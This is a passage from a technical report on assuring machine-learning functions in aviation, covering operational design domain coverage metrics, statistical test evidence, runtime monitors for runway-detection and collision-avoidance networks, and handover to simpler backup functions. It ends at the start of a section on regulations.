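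Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a way to keep such steps connected in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. Developers describe how people will use the system, define its operational domain, break the system into functions and assign some of them to the ML constituent. They then decide which attributes of the operational domain matter to that constituent and convert them into the form the constituent receives. Each row of the resulting ODD table lists a range, an expected distribution and the sensor that supplies the data.

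One example is an experimental collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb, descend or turn. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers aircraft that fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet and climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute. The network for vertical advice needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If one climbs and the other descends at the maximum rate, they close 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the ODD allows for, so the altitude difference ranges from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. If someone later extends the time to 90 seconds, a reviewer can see that the range has to grow to ±15,000 feet.

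The example also has gaps. Werner and colleagues left the distribution blank for every attribute that varies, because they expect to fill it in from the collected data. That would defeat the purpose of a coverage check, since frequencies copied from a data set will always match it. They set the pilot's reaction time to zero, although an aircraft descending at 5,000 feet per minute drops about 400 feet if its pilot takes five seconds to respond.

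The table also cannot make one range depend on another. For the runway camera, it would include every combination of distance and visibility, even a runway 5 kilometres away in 2-kilometre visibility, which the camera could not see. Such combinations look like gaps in the data until someone removes them from the table.

The ODD table for horizontal advice has 18 attributes (16 according to the text). *Machine Learning Application Approval*, the study for EASA, gives an ODD for the same use with six attributes. The shorter list leaves out the type of aircraft, for example, so helicopter encounters could enter the data unnoticed. The longer list is clearly better, but it may still be incomplete.

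### How often should each condition occur?

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible sources of expected frequencies from most to least preferred: records of real operations, a representative simulation, a physical argument and expert judgement. One physical argument is that the time left until two aircraft are closest counts down steadily, so recordings at a fixed rate should contain every value about equally often.

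To compare the data with the expected frequencies, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = P₁ ln(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ ln(P₂/Q₂) + …

P is each bin's expected share of the operation, and Q is its share of the data. If the two match in every bin, D is zero. Suppose a developer expects 60% of landings by day, 20% at dusk and 20% at night, but 90% of the pictures show day, 8% dusk and 2% night. Every bin contains pictures, so bin coverage is 100%, yet D is 0.40, mainly because the share of night pictures is a tenth of what it should be. On the rule-of-thumb scale that Stefani and colleagues suggest, 0.40 is "poor" and 0.50 is a failure.

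Stefani and colleagues tried the method on 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters between aircraft. For the altitude difference, the data filled about 90% of the bins, but D was 1.04. Most rows had altitude differences within 500 feet, while the assumed distribution was much wider. Stefani and colleagues accept that real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences, so the mismatch may be due as much to the assumed distribution as to the data.

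A standard chi-squared test was unsuitable because, with so many rows, it flags even trivial differences. It also assumes independent samples, and successive rows from one encounter are not independent. Stefani and colleagues instead used Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size. Their value of 0.17 for the altitude difference counts as "good", but that rating looks wrong. By their own formula, a V of 0.17 means that moving at most about 8% of the rows to other bins would make the data match the target, which is hard to believe when the data are bunched so tightly. The published values seem to be about ten times too small, perhaps because the calculation also divided by the number of bins.

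A test set that matches the expected frequency of each condition will contain few examples of rare conditions, and developers need those examples most. They can instead collect, say, 500 approaches in each condition and then weight each condition's error rate by its expected frequency.

### Millions of cells or 1,650 pairs

Checking parameters one at a time misses combinations such as snow at night. Suppose the runway camera's ODD has 12 parameters and developers divide each range into five bins. Taking one bin from each parameter gives 5¹² = 244,140,625 possible combinations, or cells. At 1,000 approaches a day, covering each cell once would take nearly 670 years.

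Covering every pair of values is much easier. The 12 parameters form 66 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of bins, which makes 1,650 value pairs. Each approach covers 66 of them, so 50 carefully chosen approaches can cover them all. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* anticipates a performance evaluation that covers all pairs of ODD parameters.

NIST, the US standards institute, reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that three or more cause progressively fewer. It also warns that testing all pairs is not enough. This evidence comes from conventional software, where a failure often requires only a few conditions to occur together. The pattern may not hold for a neural network, because it mixes all its inputs. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a study in which a data set with greater coverage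 led to a better model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that covering pairs is enough.

The 12 parameters also have 27,500 combinations of three values, and 50 approaches can include at most 11,000 of them, or 40%. The shadow that disrupted Boeing's taxiing network might appear only when afternoon sun, a clear sky and a particular runway direction occur together. If so, a data set could include every pair of those conditions, on different days, without including the shadow.

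The score also depends on bin width. Wider bins are easier to fill, so a team could raise its coverage by merging them. Developers should choose the bins before collecting data and make them narrow wherever the correct output changes quickly.

#### Combinations that cannot occur

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid value combinations that appear in the data. Developers can therefore raise the score without collecting more data by declaring missing combinations invalid. If the data contain 1,500 of the 1,650 pairs of values, coverage is 91%, but it rises to 100% if the developers declare the other 150 impossible.

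Each exclusion therefore needs a written reason that someone else can check. Snow lying on a runway at 30 °C is physically impossible, but at 8 °C it is ordinary in spring, so a developer cannot exclude snow from a temperature bin of 5 to 15 °C. A condition's absence from the recordings is not a good reason to exclude it, because the check is meant to find what the recordings lack. A faulty sensor can also give the model physically impossible readings, such as the 249-knot tailwind reading that an iced probe can produce, so these exclusions should not carry over to fault tests.

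A developer can use the same counting method to compare two data sets. If recordings from a new airport contain 800 value pairs and 120 of them are not in the training data, the model was not trained on 15% of the pairs recorded at that airport.

### A test on simulated encounters

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets the stricter goal of having data in every relevant cell. Its method merges related parameters, identifies dependencies between parameters, removes cells that are impossible or harmless, divides the rest into bins and lists the empty ones. The paper distinguishes between dependencies that follow from physics and those estimated statistically. A statistical estimate can show only that a combination is unlikely, so removing cells on that basis would need the certification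 authority's agreement.

The method was applied to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose neural networks give vertical advice, with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. VerticalCAS has five inputs: the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the time until they are closest and the previous advice.

| Stage | Cells | Cells with data |
|---|---|---|
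| All five inputs | 55,296,000 | Not reported |
| One bin each for the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advice | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Unreachable and diverging encounters removed | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

One rule removes cells where the vertical gap is too large to lead to a near collision. The intruder flies level, the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and a near collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. With t seconds left, a near collision is possible only if the gap is no more than about 100 + 53t feet, which is about 630 feet at ten seconds. This rule is sound whatever the network advises, as long as the aircraft stays within its maximum vertical rate.

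Another rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Stefani and colleagues consider these harmless and say that the method discards no safety-relevant combination. But a faulty network could output an instruction to climb back towards an intruder while the aircraft is safely descending away from it. That error would occur in the discarded cells, so anyone applying the rule assumes that the network behaves correctly there, which the tests are supposed to establish.

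The largest reduction in the number of cells, by a factor of 288, comes from giving two inputs a single bin each. The simulated intruder always flew level, so the data contain no evidence about climbing or descending intruders. A cell also counts as covered regardless of the previous advice, although the network uses that advice as an input.

Nearly two million rows filled only 6,455 cells, so even a large data set can have low coverage. The percentage of cells filled fell after the last reduction because that step removed 69% of the filled cells. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations to fill cells. The method's most useful product is probably its list of 74,415 empty cells, which developers can use to create new simulated encounters.

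Stefani and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and did not need to merge any parameters. Coverage would be much harder to show for a camera, because two pictures with the same 12 parameter values can look very different, whereas the inputs of VerticalCAS are the parameters themselves. EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. The *Machine Learning Application Approval* study tried several ways to assess completeness in tables and images and found that none was enough alone and all needed expert analysis.

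### Covering a condition and performing well in it

A cell counts as covered once it contains a data point, whether or not the network gave the right answer there. In the runway experiment by Paul and colleagues, the network trained on all four conditions had plenty of night pictures, but its squared error was still four to six times as large at night as in the daytime conditions. Developers therefore have to measure separately how often the network fails in the covered cells.

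#### The rule of three

The 3/N limit used earlier for noise tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose the network fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. If the failure rate were above this bound, the chance of n successes in a row would be less than 5%.

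For a single trial, the exact equation gives p = 0.95. If developers ran one successful test in every cell, coverage would be complete, but each test alone would only support a failure rate below 95% in its cell. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 successes per cell, or about 4.5 million encounters for the 76,416 cells of VerticalCAS, which is feasible in a simulator but not in flight.

The flight hours needed to test for rare failures quickly become impractical. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10 million flight hours takes 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly them. If one failure occurred, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours flown, and the fleet would need 47 million hours in total. Flight tests can therefore support claims about fairly common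 failures, but claims about very rare ones have to rest largely on other evidence, such as an independent backup.

Learning theory offers bounds on the error rate in operation that do not need a separate test set, but they are rarely useful for large networks. EASA quotes one based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With a VC dimension of 100,000 and a million training examples, this bound is the training error plus 55 percentage points.

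#### Why 1,000 landings may count as 20

The trials also have to represent the conditions that the claim covers. If a network handles 1,000 independent landings without a failure, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.3%. If only 20 of those landings were in snow, the bound for snow is about 14%. The other 980 landings support a lower bound for snow only if there is reason to think that the network fails no more often in snow than elsewhere.

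Correlated trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a team makes 3,000 successful landings, 300 at each of ten airports. If every landing is independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But landings at one airport share its runway markings, lights and surroundings, so their outcomes are correlated. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between any two trials in the same group. With m = 300 and r = 0.1, the divisor is 30.9, so the 3,000 landings are equivalent to about 97 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 3%.

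In the extreme case, whether the network works depends only on the airport. The team then has ten trials, however many landings it records at each airport, and up to 26% of airports could still cause failures. To show that fewer than 5% do, the network would have to succeed at 59 randomly chosen airports.

Repeated use weakens a test set too. If the network fails some test cases and the developers retrain it on them, a perfect score on the same test is weak evidence of how it will perform on new flights. EASA warns that such a change may invalidate the test data and require a new independent set.

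### What validation should cover for new conditions

Checking coverage of the listed parameters cannot reveal that a parameter is missing from the list. If runway width is not listed and every runway in the data is 45 metres wide, the data can fully cover the list and still include no narrow runways. Validation therefore has to begin with a search for missing parameters. Experts in flight operations, the sensors and the model can follow the signal from the scene through the lens and preprocessing, and ask at each point what else could change it. They should also compare their list with incident reports and with other teams' lists for similar functions.

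The network's errors can also point to missing parameters. Suppose it misses 1% of runways, and a withheld airport contributes 400 independent approaches. At that rate, you would expect about four misses, give or take two. If there are 20 and the listed parameters don't explain them, the airport probably has some feature that nobody listed.

Developers should withhold complete airports, seasons and aircraft from the training data, and some tests should use an airport, season and aircraft that were all withheld. Testing on a new aircraft matters because its camera may sit at a slightly different angle. Developers should report the numbers of airports, seasons and aircraft alongside the number of approaches, because each limits the conclusions the test can support.

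Boundary tests need their own plan, since ordinary flights rarely reach several limits together. Combining a limit from each of the 12 parameters gives 4,096 corners, but there are only 264 pairs of limits. Developers can test every feasible pair and add the corners judged most dangerous in the safety assessment. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a DLR project that generates simulated scenarios inside the ODD and on its edges, measures their coverage and can help refine the ODD's parameters. The simulator can vary rain, snow, fog and daylight, but the description contains no test results.

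Tests should continue just outside the ODD because an aircraft can cross a limit before anyone notices. If the camera function requires 3 kilometres of visibility and the reported visibility can be 20% too high, the function will sometimes operate at 2.5 kilometres. Developers need to know whether its error grows gradually below 3 kilometres or jumps at 2.9. If it jumps, they should raise the required visibility to leave a margin.

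Once the function is in service, a fleet can meet conditions that testing missed. A hundred aircraft that each land four times a day make 146,000 landings a year, so a condition that occurs once in 10,000 landings will come up about 15 times. To learn from those landings, the operator has to record the inputs and compare the network's output with a reference, such as the satellite position. Otherwise, a network error that the pilot corrects may go unrecorded.

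Developers can use service data to add a parameter to the ODD, narrow a range or correct an expected frequency. For instance, if an airline's new routes involve more snowy landings, the overall error rate can rise even though the network and the permitted ranges have not changed. The developers then have to decide whether the function still meets its requirement. If they retrain the network, they need new test data from the changed operation.

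## Can unsuitable inputs be detected in flight?

In flight, a runtime monitor can't compare a model's output with the correct answer, as testers can during development, so it has to look for indirect signs that the output may be wrong. It can check the flight conditions against the limits in the operational design domain (ODD), look for inputs unlike the development data, use the model's own estimate of its error, or compare the output with data from other sensors or known geometry.

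### What each kind of check can catch

#### Parameter limits

A limit check for the runway camera might cover distance, roll angle and visibility. It detects a new condition if the developers listed the parameter that changed and the aircraft can measure it. It misses inlier and novelty data, whose values all lie within the limits. It detects a sensor fault only if the fault pushes a reading out of range, and a smear on the lens may not change any listed parameter. Ordinary noise doesn't trigger the check unless a reading is close to a limit.

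#### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the development data. Some detectors use simple properties of a picture, such as its brightness. Others use the values inside the network, since an unusual picture may produce unusual values there. Both can flag conditions that nobody listed, as well as many camera faults.

An unusual input doesn't always lead to a wrong output, and an ordinary-looking one sometimes does. The 30-metre runway in the earlier example looks as wide in the image as a 45-metre runway farther away, so a detector is unlikely to flag it, even though the network's distance estimate is wrong by a kilometre. A frozen camera frame also looks normal. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that good scores at spotting unusual data can give a false impression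 of safety. They recommend judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors using a network's internal values also have errors that no tuning can remove, because a network has no reason to learn features its task doesn't need. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its internal values to flag pictures of dogs. The detector had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it had a 53.7% chance of ranking a random dog picture as more unusual than a random ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its internal values for the two overlapped heavily. The same problem might arise when a network trained to detect runways is shown a taxiway.

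#### Predicted uncertainty

A network can also estimate how far off its own answer may be. This can work well for noise if the training data contained similar noise, because the network can learn that grainy pictures lead to larger errors.

Conformal prediction gives such estimates a firmer statistical basis. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to runway detection. In the simplest version of the method, developers measure a detector's errors on a separate set of pictures and find the margin that covers, say, 95% of those errors. If the margin is 3 pixels, the system enlarges every predicted box by 3 pixels on each side.

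The 95% applies only when the pictures taken in flight resemble those used to set the margin. At night the errors might reach 12 pixels while the margin stays at 3. A system can vary the margin from picture to picture, but *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that conformal prediction cannot fully compensate for a detector weakened by unfamiliar data. Predicted uncertainty is therefore least reliable in new conditions and during sensor faults, when monitoring is most important.

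#### Consistency

The remaining option is to compare the output with a reference that should agree with it, such as the satellite position or the known shape of the runway. This can catch a plausible but wrong answer whatever the cause. It fails if the same cause makes both the output and the reference wrong, as can also happen with voting among redundant sensors, or if the wrong answer happens to agree with the reference.

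| Check | Sensor noise | Degraded or failed sensor | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter limits | Usually passes it | Catches readings out of range; misses plausible wrong readings | Catches listed, measurable conditions; misses unlisted ones |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Catches strong noise, but may reject noise that the model tolerates | Catches faults that change the input's appearance; misses a sharp frozen frame | Catches unusual-looking inputs; misses a changed relation between input and output |
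| Predicted uncertainty | Good for noise like that in training | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Consistency | Catches noise that causes a large conflict | Often the best check; misses shared faults | Catches answers that conflict with other evidence; misses those that fit |

### Flight tests above a landing pad

An air taxi should not land if there are people on the pad. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a six-rotor drone to test a system for detecting them at the German Aerospace Center. A small neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people, and a monitor assessed whether the network's output could be trusted. Four sub-monitors checked whether conditions were within the operational design domain (ODD).

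| Sub-monitor | Permitted range | Source of the measurement | Conditions flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 metres | Satellite altitude minus the terrain height from a map | 10 to 80 metres |
| Speed | Up to 10 metres per second | Flight controller | 5 and 15 metres per second |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | The drone's attitude | Vertical, and tilted 45° forward or backward |
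| Position | Four overlapping zones on one airfield | Satellite position | The same planned route each time |

The limits on height and angle keep people at roughly the size and shape they have in the training pictures. The position limit keeps the camera above the airfield's fairly uniform surface and away from streets, trees and houses. These checks depend on their own sensors. If the camera slipped on its mount, for example, the angle check would still pass because the drone's attitude would be normal.

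A separate monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (used here as a proxy for contrast). It can compare each property with its distribution in the training data. It can also combine the properties into a single distance that accounts for the correlations between them. This distance could flag a picture whose values are ordinary individually but unusual together.

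The team made 12 flights in October 2022, using mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 pictures, of which they labelled a random 587. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the operational design domain (ODD), these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

The limits clearly separated easier pictures from harder ones, but the size of the improvement depends on the test plan, in which six of the 12 flights were planned to break a limit. An aircraft that rarely leaves its operational design domain (ODD) would gain much less from the monitor.

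The network also missed 13% of the mannequins within the ODD. Limit checks can't flag these misses, because every parameter was in range. The network could process up to 15 pictures a second, so a hovering aircraft would get many chances to find each person, but the network may miss the same person in all the pictures taken moments apart.

On the last flight, three layers of clear tape covered the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with its camera vertical, so these pictures would have passed the limit checks on height, speed and angle. Their brightness, saturation and entropy were also similar to those on other flights. Only the edge measure separated the blurred pictures from the rest, with values of at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any threshold between these values would have worked, but the team analysed the pictures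 after the flight and tried only one kind of blur.

Torens and colleagues do not report how often the monitor rejected pictures that the network had handled correctly. They had also not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the tests give little evidence of how it would affect a landing.

### How much do combined monitors help?

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues measured both missed errors and false rejections in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They trained a small runway detector on simulated pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test pictures, by a fairly strict standard for the position of the box around the runway.

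They tried three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The second used the same four image properties as the German team. The third stored the ranges of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejected inputs that produced values outside those ranges. The percentages below come from their published rates.

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers among accepted pictures |
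|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the wrong answers, which sounds useful until you compare it with chance. Rejecting 40.8% of the pictures at random would catch about 40.8% of the wrong answers. The first two monitors did hardly better than chance on their own, while the one that used internal values did about twice as well. The low error rate of an accepted picture is what matters to an aircraft, and it barely improved. (There may still be good reason to reject a correct answer outside the ODD, because nobody has shown that the network is reliable there.)

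The picture-property monitor rejected many more pictures when Dario and colleagues added noise, blur or fog, but its rejections depended little on whether the network could handle the pictures. At the lowest noise level, the network was still right on 68% of the pictures, but the monitor rejected almost all of them. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the pictures. The monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred pictures, about the same as without blur, and caught fewer than one in six of the wrong answers.

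The network was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures with strong noise, and the monitor of internal values caught only about 6% of these errors. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the network's detections, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate monitor of this type. It splits a network's internal values into 512 components and separates those that follow the runway's structure from those that follow haze, lighting and colour. The monitor uses 34 components, mostly structural, to judge whether the network has found enough of a runway to be trusted. Its AUROC was 0.96, but the data set was artificial.

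### Checking a runway against its known shape

Satellite receivers have long been able to detect a bad measurement using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. With more than four, it can check whether a single position fits all the measurements. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAIM to runway images.

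#### From corners to a decision

The system first crops the picture to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. A network then produces a coarse map for each of the runway's four corners, with high values where the corner is likely to be. The system turns these values into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the map positions, which can locate a corner to a fraction of a pixel.

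The network also predicts a standard deviation σ for each corner's horizontal and vertical position. If e is the error in one coordinate, a standard way to train σ is to minimise

½(e/σ)² + ln σ

A σ that is too small makes the first term large, and one that is too large increases the second, so the average is lowest when σ matches the typical error. The predictions are calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as σ implies. For example, about 68% of Gaussian errors should be smaller than one σ.

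Next, a solver searches for the aircraft pose (position and orientation) from which the runway's known corners would appear closest to the predicted corners. It gives more weight to corners with a small σ.

Finally, the system calculates where the corners should appear from that pose. The differences from the network's predictions are the residuals, r, and the system adds up their squares in units of σ:

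s = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + … + (r₈/σ₈)²

The system rejects the predicted corners if the misfit s is too large, which means that no pose fits them well. The four corners have eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with the predicted σ, the chance that s exceeds a threshold T is about e^(−T/2). A threshold of 9.2 would therefore reject about 1% of good pictures.

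#### Results

Valentin and colleagues trained the network on about 10,000 pictures and validated it on 1,261. Its average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the underlying image network, and the system processed 30 to 60 pictures a second on an ordinary laptop. In the version they studied further, σ was typically about 1 pixel and slightly too small, so they suggest increasing it by about 20% for safety-critical use. The training formula printed in the paper gives the second term twice the standard weight, which would make σ too small, but this may be a misprint.

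To test the rejection step, the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's predictions, imitating a mistake they had seen the network make. The values of s for the unaltered predictions closely followed the expected distribution, and the values for the altered predictions were clearly separate from them.

This is good evidence that the method catches a large error at one end of the runway. It doesn't show how small an error the method can catch, because they tried only one size. They split the pictures at random, so the same runways may appear in both training and validation, an overlap that Dario and colleagues avoided. Every crop contained the whole runway, so the test didn't cover failures to find the runway.

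#### Errors that fit another position

The residuals reveal only errors that a change of pose can't explain. If the network shifts all four corners 10 pixels to the right in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the effect is almost the same as turning the camera by 0.3°. The solver changes the orientation to match, the residuals stay close to zero, and the system accepts the picture. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors.

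Even an error that doesn't fit exactly can pass. In the earlier example, the picture was smeared sideways by 3.5 pixels. If the runway is 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, and its near end is 3 kilometres away, its ends should be 30 and 15 pixels wide. If the network places the edges at the outer limits of the smear, the widths become 33.5 and 18.5 pixels. The closest fit is a distance of 2,640 metres, from which the ends would be 34.1 and 16.0 pixels wide. With a σ of 1 pixel for every coordinate, s is about 3.4, and ordinary noise would produce a larger value in 18% of pictures. The system would therefore accept a distance 360 metres too short.

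A larger σ makes such errors even harder to catch. If the network doubles σ because of the blur, s falls to a quarter of its previous value.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a protection level, which is a bound that the error should exceed only with a small, chosen probability, even if a fault has gone undetected. The system counts as available only while this bound is below the largest error the operation allows.

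One simulation used a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with 1 pixel of noise. With the runway's four corners as reference points, the protection level for distance was more than 400 metres from 1 kilometre away and more than 700 metres from 2 kilometres. If another sensor supplied the aircraft's orientation, the protection level at 2 kilometres fell below 140 metres. Using 30 points along the runway instead of four corners reduced the protection level at 1 kilometre to less than 26 metres.

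These figures assume that points fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because nobody has measured real fault rates for such networks. With four corners, the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time, because it needs the other three to determine the pose. Two or more independent faults would occur together in about 6 pictures in 100 million. But if one corner fault in 100 came from something that affects several corners, such as blur, multiple faults would occur in about 4 pictures in a million, which is 40% of the total risk allowed in the simulation.

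It therefore makes sense to compare the resulting position with a source that doesn't use the camera, such as satellite navigation or a radio altimeter, which could expose an error that fits the runway's shape perfectly.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 approach in 1,000 is unsuitable for the camera function. A monitor catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 approaches, 100 are unsuitable and the monitor catches 99. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 suitable ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

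99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The monitor is still useful, because it reduces undetected unsuitable approaches from 100 to 1. But a crew that sees ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all of them. To make half the alarms correct, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1%.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common unsuitable approaches are. If 1 in 20 approaches is unsuitable during a snowy month, 84% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. In a test set where half the approaches are unsuitable, the figure would be 99%, which is almost useless for predicting the share in normal service.

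A one-minute approach filmed at 15 pictures a second produces 900 pictures. If each picture had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, almost every approach would have at least one. Limiting false alarms to 1% of approaches would require a rate of about 1 in 90,000 pictures. Real false alarms are not independent and tend to come in runs, so developers have to measure the rate over complete approaches.

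A high AUROC can hide the same problem. If the scores for suitable and unsuitable inputs follow two Gaussian curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 that falsely flags 1% of suitable inputs catches only about 56% of unsuitable ones. To catch 99%, it would have to falsely flag about 44% of suitable inputs.

### Handing over to a simpler function

The system also needs a way to respond when a monitor finds a problem. In the runtime-assurance design that AVSI describes, a learned function is normally in control while a monitor watches for unsafe behaviour. If the monitor detects any, a switch hands control to a simpler backup. Developers can build the monitor, switch and backup to existing standards, even though they can't fully verify the learned function.

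A monitor can check whether the aircraft is operating safely without deciding whether every output is right. In AVSI's example of an image classifier in an autopilot, a requirement such as "correct 93% of the time" is hard to check in flight, but conventional methods can check whether the aircraft stays a safe distance from other objects. This works only if ordinary instruments can measure the distance. For functions that conventional technology can't perform, AVSI suggests monitoring the learned system's internal data, which has the same difficulties as out-of-distribution detection.

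#### Enough time

According to AVSI, this design is safe only if it detects and stops bad behaviour quickly enough. Suppose a wrong output moves a landing aircraft sideways at 2 metres per second, and the backup must recover it before it is 20 metres off course. The aircraft would reach that limit in 10 seconds. If the switch to the backup and the recovery manoeuvre take 7 seconds, the monitor must act within 3 seconds, before the aircraft is 6 metres off course. Waiting for several bad pictures in a row would use up some of those 3 seconds.

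#### A backup that can cope

The backup may be less capable than the learned function, but AVSI requires evidence that it is sufficient in every anticipated situation. Climbing away for another approach may be enough on most days, but not for an aircraft nearly out of fuel. Torens and colleagues chose a human pilot as the backup, who is given a warning light, a count of recently rejected pictures and the live camera view. The pilot might do well in daylight but badly in fog, which hides the pad from people as well as from the network.

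False alarms also increase how often the aircraft relies on the backup. The monitor in the base-rate example would hand over to the backup on 1.1% of approaches, more than ten times as often as conditions required. The backup could fail unnoticed while idle, so the system has to test it regularly.

#### Independence

AVSI calls for the monitor and backup to be suitably separated from the learned function, including their sensors, power, interfaces and computers. The trusted components should control the switch, so that a faulty network can't remain in control.

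A backup with separate software is not enough if it uses the same sensor. If a blocked pitot tube causes an airspeed network to give a wrong speed, a conventional air data computer connected to that tube will also be wrong. Similarly, a second network doesn't protect against dirt on a shared camera. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies a monitor for a camera-based taxiing system. According to Torens and colleagues, the monitor can switch to either another network or a conventional controller. The choice should depend on the cause, because another network may help at an unfamiliar time of day, but a dirty lens requires a controller that doesn't need the camera.

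### How to validate the monitor

Developers first have to define a failure in terms of the output, such as a runway position that is wrong by more than the landing allows. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) similarly counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, however unusual the input. Dario and colleagues use three suitable measures. Safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the monitor rejects a wrong answer, residual hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong answer, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one. It is also useful to compare the monitor with random rejection, as above.

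The monitor needs to be tested on data that was not used to train it or set its thresholds. Some types of problem should appear only in the test. Li and colleagues found that the internal features that were best for detecting one kind of unusual image worked less well on others, so a monitor tuned on fog could do worse on snow. The tests also need to include normal flights in difficult but permitted conditions, like NADIR's false-alarm cases.

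By the rule of three, a monitor must catch about 300 unsuitable approaches in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of them. If 1 in 1,000 approaches is unsuitable, encountering 300 would take around 300,000 ordinary flights, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation and fault injection. False alarms are easier to measure in service because they can occur on any suitable approach, and nearly all approaches are suitable.

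Developers should also measure how often the monitor misses the inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of bad inputs on average. Multiplying these rates gives 1 undetected error in 100,000 approaches. But if the monitor misses half of the inputs the model gets wrong, perhaps because both use the same internal features, the true rate is 1 in 2,000.

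AVSI says a monitor should be developed as rigorously as the failure classification of the function it monitors requires. Tests should therefore include failures of the monitor's own sensors. For the landing-pad system, testers could freeze the satellite-based altitude reading at 40 metres while the drone climbs to 80. They could also trigger several monitors at once, since AVSI points out that their responses might interfere with each other.

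The last step is to test the whole handover in a simulator where the outputs steer the aircraft. The backup should start from the aircraft's position, speed and attitude when the alarm comes, including the error that has already built up. The tests should also cover the return to the learned function, because an input that fluctuates around a threshold could make control switch back and forth.

If the developers retrain the model, they need to validate the monitor again. The retrained model can fail on different inputs, and its internal values may no longer match the ranges stored in the monitor.

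## What do aviation authorities and standards ask for?

Airworthiness law already requires a learned function to work in all foreseeable conditions. As of early December 2026, EASA's specifications for machine learning are still a proposal, and the industry standard meant to support them was a draft in late October.

### What is in force and what is still a draft

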